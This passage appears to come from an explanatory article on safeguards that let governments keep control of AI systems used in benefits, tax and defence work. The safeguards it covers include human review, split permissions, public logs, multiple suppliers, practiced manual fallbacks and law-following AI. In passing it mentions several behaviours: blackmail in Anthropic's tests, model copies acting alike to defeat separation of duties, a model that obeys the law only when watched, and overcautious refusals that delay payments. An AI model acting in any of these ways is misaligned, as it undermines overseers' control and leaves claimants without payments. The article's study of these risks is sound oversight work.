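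Britain kept the EU's data protection rules when it left the union, but in 2025 Parliament made it easier to use fully automated decisions, as long as people can object and ask for a human to step in. The US budget office also requires human oversight of high-impact AI, with exceptions.

A person who checks decisions can catch obvious mistakes, and an appeal lets a wrongly refused tenant challenge the decision. But officials can miss wrong suggestions, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did, and people don't appeal when they are overpaid or when an audit never happens.

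The main drawback of having officers check each decision is the staff time it takes. If an agency decides a million claims a year and an officer spends ten minutes checking each, the checks need about 100 full-time officers. Managers who bought the AI to save money will want officers to spend one minute instead, and an approval given that quickly means very little.

#### Separate permissions

An agency can also limit each AI system's permissions. Estonia's Aruait project, for instance, separates an agent's permission to read records from its permission to change them. In a payment office, one system might prepare a batch of payments and another approve it, and neither could edit the log.

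Having separate systems add payees and approve payments would stop a single system from paying a fake recipient on its own. It would not stop a system from misusing a permission it needs, such as choosing which claims to examine first. It could also fail if copies of one model did both jobs, since they might act alike, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests.

Permissions also depend on the people who hand them out, who can make mistakes, as Treasury staff did with the DOGE team.

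Separation also slows work. Each barrier reduces the speed that makes AI agents attractive, and officials under pressure to clear a backlog will ask for exceptions.

#### Logs as public records

Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not simply delete and many of which journalists and citizens can request. It also wants software to automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a special court. It suggests stronger protection for national security whistleblowers and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit AI used in national security. The proposals focus mainly on the military, intelligence and law enforcement, but they would suit tax and benefits offices at least as well, since much less of their work is secret.

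Logs would help most after a shutdown, when officials need to know which decisions to reverse. If each entry records which model handled a claim, what evidence it received and what it changed, the agency could recheck only the affected claims. It could also find out when the problem started and which backups were made before then.

Forethought thinks AI could be easier to audit than people, because it reasons in writing and creates records as it works, and other AI systems can check both. This advantage may not last, since the UK AI Security Institute has warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

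Keeping logs long enough also matters. Under the EU's AI Act, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws require more. Robodebt ran for four years, so logs kept for only six months could have been deleted long before anyone asked for them.

Logging also creates problems with storage, privacy and review. Logs of benefit claims contain medical and financial details that someone has to remove before publication. A large agency would produce far more entries than its staff could read, so it would need more AI to search them, which should come from a different developer.

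#### Several independent suppliers

According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that whatever the merits of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". The State Department could remove Claude quickly because its chatbot already ran on several models.

A government with several AI suppliers can turn to another if it has a problem with one, and its offices are less likely to all fail at the same time. One company's model can also check another's work. However, models from different companies can share a bias, as they did in favoring ads written by AI. Two suppliers may also depend on the same cloud company, and losing it would stop both.

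Each additional model an agency uses needs its own contract, security review and staff training. According to Scientific American, each model also fails in its own characteristic ways, which users learn to recognize over months. Deep discounts also push agencies toward relying on one model. Anthropic, for example, offered its services to each US agency for $1 a year, which makes it hard to justify paying full price for a spare.

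#### A manual fallback that staff have practiced

The simplest fallback for a benefits agency is to repeat last month's payments, using a copy of the payment records that the AI cannot change. Some people would receive too much or too little, and new claimants would receive nothing. But most recipients who rent could still pay their rent while officials worked out what had happened.

That would give the agency a month or two. After that, it would need people who know how to decide claims, which is hard to learn from a manual alone. The agency could maintain this skill by having officers decide one claim in 20 without AI. For an agency with a million claims a year, at half an hour each, that would take about 15 full-time officers.

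Fifteen officers could not run the agency alone, but they could train others. Their decisions could also be compared with the AI's. If the AI refused many more claims in three cities than the officers did, someone could ask why. Small biases might still go unnoticed, because officers disagree with one another and make many mistakes.

This is the safeguard agencies are most likely to neglect, because it looks wasteful in any year without an emergency. After the order against Anthropic, the Department of Health and Human Services started some of this work by telling its divisions to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Doing this before an emergency would cost very little.

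#### AI that follows the law

Forethought also supports developing "law-following AI", which would put the law ahead of its user's instructions. Of the six safeguards, only this one works directly against leaders who misuse their own systems, and it would work before the harm happens.

Forethought lists several questions that researchers still have to answer, including which laws an AI should have to follow, how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them, and in which situations the duty to obey them should apply. A more modest duty would only forbid AI systems from helping to undermine the constitutional order, though even that would be hard to assess. Forethought also thinks current tests of qualities such as lawfulness are not good enough.

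An AI that obeyed the law would not have prevented every scandal in government automation. Dutch judges accepted the harsh childcare benefit rules for years, so a law-following AI would probably have demanded full repayment too. Robodebt is a better case for law-following AI, because an AI that agreed with the government's own lawyers and refused to send the debt letters would have caused an argument much earlier.

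The safeguard also depends on the training working, and a misaligned model might follow the law only when it thought someone was checking. The main drawback is unnecessary refusals, which would delay payments.

### The risk of moving too slowly

These safeguards take time, and a government might decide that using very little AI is safest. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that this would be dangerous too. It draws on American evidence from early 2025, when private companies were adopting AI much faster than federal agencies, and private-sector job listings were four times more likely than federal ones to involve AI.

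One of her concerns is that a government without AI would struggle to understand what the companies it regulates were doing, to negotiate with them, or to respond to an emergency that AI had caused. Citizens might also stop taking democratic institutions seriously if those institutions became much slower and less competent than everyone else.

Her argument about timing is more directly relevant to taking back control. A government that adopts AI gradually can train its staff, test each system and build its own tools. One that holds back may suddenly adopt AI in a crisis, when it has no time for testing, less bargaining power and more powerful systems to manage. It would also have few people who could tell a good system from a bad one.

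Vaintrob accepts that hasty adoption could let outsiders influence government decisions or put unsafe systems in important jobs. She also warns that even steady adoption could backfire if officials got used to the risks and wanted more automation than they could handle. She therefore recommends judging each measure by how much it helps adoption and how much risk it removes, rather than simply choosing between speeding up and slowing down.

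Her advice also applies to the safeguards. If they are too burdensome, agencies will drop them in an emergency, when they matter most. Clumsy rules can even make things worse by giving the appearance of safety. She prefers rules that are easy to follow and will still make sense as AI improves. Forethought's proposals come with a similar caution that some of them might slow the government down while its foreign competitors speed up.

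Vaintrob's account is now partly out of date, and the United States looks more likely to adopt AI in the rushed way she warned about than to adopt it slowly. The IRS, for example, lost many of its AI specialists before most of its AI was ready.

For a government in that position, Vaintrob recommends preparing teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, along with a few light rules for avoiding the worst mistakes. She also suggests that people outside government build backups for the government's most important functions, in case an agency can no longer perform them.
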